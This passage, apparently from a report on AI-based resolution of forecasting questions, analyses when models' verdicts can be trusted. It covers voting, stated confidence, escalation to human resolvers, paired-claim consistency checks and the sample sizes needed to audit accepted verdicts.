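Voting barely improves the verdicts, but disagreement between models and low confidence both mark questions that the models are likely to get wrong. A developer can escalate those questions to a human resolver. Kota divided the questions by whether the vote was unanimous and whether the models' average stated confidence was above or below its median of 0.91.

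| Models' verdicts | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| Unanimous, low confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.5% | 20 |
| Split, low confidence | 165 | 58.2% | 69 |

Split votes were right 58% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Accuracy varied greatly with stated confidence when the vote was unanimous, but not at all when it was split.

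Suppose that people take 13 minutes per question, as the expert hired by Bosse and colleagues did, and that they are always right. The cost and benefit of each policy are then as follows:

| Questions that people resolve | Number | Human hours | Wrong verdicts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 203 |
| Split votes | 211 | 46 | 114 |
| All except unanimous, high-confidence votes | 626 | 136 | 12 |
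| All | 1,189 | 258 | 0 |

Passing the questions with split votes to people takes about 31 minutes of work for each error removed. Adding the questions with unanimous but low-confidence votes takes about 53 minutes per error. Having people resolve the remaining 563 questions would take 122 hours to find 12 errors, or about ten hours each. Most projects would sensibly stop before that last step, but an exchange with millions of dollars at stake on a single contract might not.

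The table's estimates are optimistic. Escalated questions are harder than average, so they probably take longer than 13 minutes. The expert in the study by Bosse and colleagues needed up to 55 minutes for some questions, even with AI assistance. People also make mistakes, and if they were wrong on 2% of the 626 escalated questions, they would add about 13 errors, more than the models' remaining 12.

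The 97.9% figure is uncertain too. With 12 errors in 563 questions, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.7%. Kota also set the confidence cutoff on the same questions used to measure how well it worked. A developer should choose the cutoff on one set of questions, test it on another, and repeat this after replacing the model, because two models' answers with a confidence of 0.91 may be correct at different rates.

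Besides stated confidence, the size of a model's bet may signal how reliable its answer is. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had models predict whether other models would solve mathematics and logic problems, and gave them imaginary money to bet on each prediction. Their biggest bets were right 168 times out of 170, while their smallest were right 74% of the time. This supports the idea that models can rank their own answers by reliability, but the biggest bets made up only 3% of the total, and the study's problems didn't involve missing news reports, which can make forecasting questions hard to resolve.

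Asking one model the same question many times is a weaker test. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a hard multiple-choice science test. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were at graduate level, so the rate is weak evidence about today's resolvers. But repetition mainly shows whether a model is consistent, and a model that has misunderstood a question can repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

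### A stronger model or a paid challenger

Bosse and colleagues sent the 131 questions with split answers, 8.7% of the total, to Claude Opus 4.5 instead of a person. At 13 minutes per question, people would have needed about 28 hours. Kota's three models disagreed on 17.7% of questions, about twice the rate. Copies of one model may agree more often than different models do because they share the same tendencies, but the two studies also used different questions and searches.

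Opus overruled about a quarter of the Gemini majorities, but nobody has published how often it was right on the split questions. The expert's random sample of 100 would include only about nine split questions. To find out whether a tiebreaker can replace a person, a developer could have people resolve all the split questions once and compare their answers with the tiebreaker's.

Even a perfect tiebreaker would have left many errors in place. The sample implied about 73 wrong verdicts among the 1,499. If Opus got as many as 30% of its 131 questions wrong, that would account for about 39 of those errors, and the other 34 would have to be unanimous mistakes by the Gemini agents.

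UMA instead relies on people to flag doubtful outcomes by posting a bond against them. According to Kota, people dispute only about 1.5% of UMA's proposals. At that rate, a set of 1,189 questions would produce about 18 disputes instead of 211 split votes.

A challenger can also know something that every model missed. All three of Kota's models denied that Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, and because they agreed, their votes gave no sign of trouble. A trader who had bet on Yes and had watched the show would have disputed that verdict at once. This protection depends on someone following the question and having a reason to pay the bond. It works well for a large contract and not at all for a research benchmark, where nobody loses money if an obscure question resolves wrongly.

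Disputes also show that escalating a question to people does not guarantee a good verdict. In the argument over whether the agreement between the United States and Iran was "permanent", people disagreed about the rule just as models might. A lawsuit covered in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) alleges that Polymarket's resolution process can be manipulated. The benefit of escalation therefore depends on who receives the question. A paid expert with time to search and no stake in the answer is a better choice than a vote among people who may have bet on it.

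### Mistakes on which every model agrees

More than half of the errors in Kota's majority vote, 114 of 203, were unanimous. A filter based on disagreement cannot catch any of them. The confidence cutoff catches most, but it misses those where the models all relied on the same incomplete evidence. In Kohli's panel, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from nine independent judges. That comparison probably overstates the failure, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, and the majority view of 100 people is not always the one correct answer.

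One simple check is to ask each question in two opposite forms. Gorbett and colleagues paired false claims with their true opposites, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake, and it can be detected without knowing which claim is true. After a correction for the models' general tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the dataset.

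A resolver could ask separately whether an event happened and whether it failed to happen. This would catch a model that agrees with whatever it is asked, but not the more typical error of finding no report and concluding that the event didn't happen. A model making that error would wrongly answer No to "Did Powell host?" and Yes to "Did Powell fail to host?", and the check would miss it because the two answers are consistent.

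The remaining way to find unanimous errors is for people to check a random sample of the verdicts that the system would otherwise accept. If people check only questions that look doubtful, they will mostly find the errors that the filter already catches and learn nothing about the rest. The checker should also search for evidence before seeing the models' verdict or sources, since someone who starts from the same ten articles is likely to reach the same conclusion.

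### How many verdicts to check

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the accepted verdicts are wrong. If the true error rate were 2%, the chance of checking n random verdicts and finding no errors would be 0.98ⁿ. The sample is large enough when that chance is at most 5%:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3

The developer therefore has to check 149 verdicts and find no errors at all. If the sample may contain an error or two, it has to be larger:

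| Errors allowed in the sample | Verdicts to check | Hours at 13 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 32 |
| 1 | 236 | 51 |
| 2 | 313 | 68 |

The developer has to choose a row before starting. A developer who finds an error in the first 149 verdicts and keeps extending the sample until it passes has more than a 5% chance of approving a system that is wrong 2% of the time.

With the smallest sample, which requires 149 checks without an error, a resolver with a true error rate of 1% would pass only 22% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the developer would have to spend about 210 hours checking nearly 1,000 verdicts and allow about 12 errors. Kota's best group, with an observed error rate of 2.1%, would average about three errors in 149 checks and would nearly always fail.

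For a small question set, showing that the error rate is below 2% can take almost as much work as resolving every question by hand. The work is easier to justify for a system that resolves thousands of questions a month, because the required sample hardly grows with the number of verdicts. The result applies only to the models, prompts and mix of questions that the developer tested, so changing any of them requires a new audit.

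A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate on one subject. Kota's weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of those about companies. If most accepted verdicts concern sports, a random sample may contain very few about companies, and their errors will barely affect the overall rate. A developer who needs a guarantee for each subject has to sample 149 accepted verdicts from each, or send the weakest subjects straight to people.
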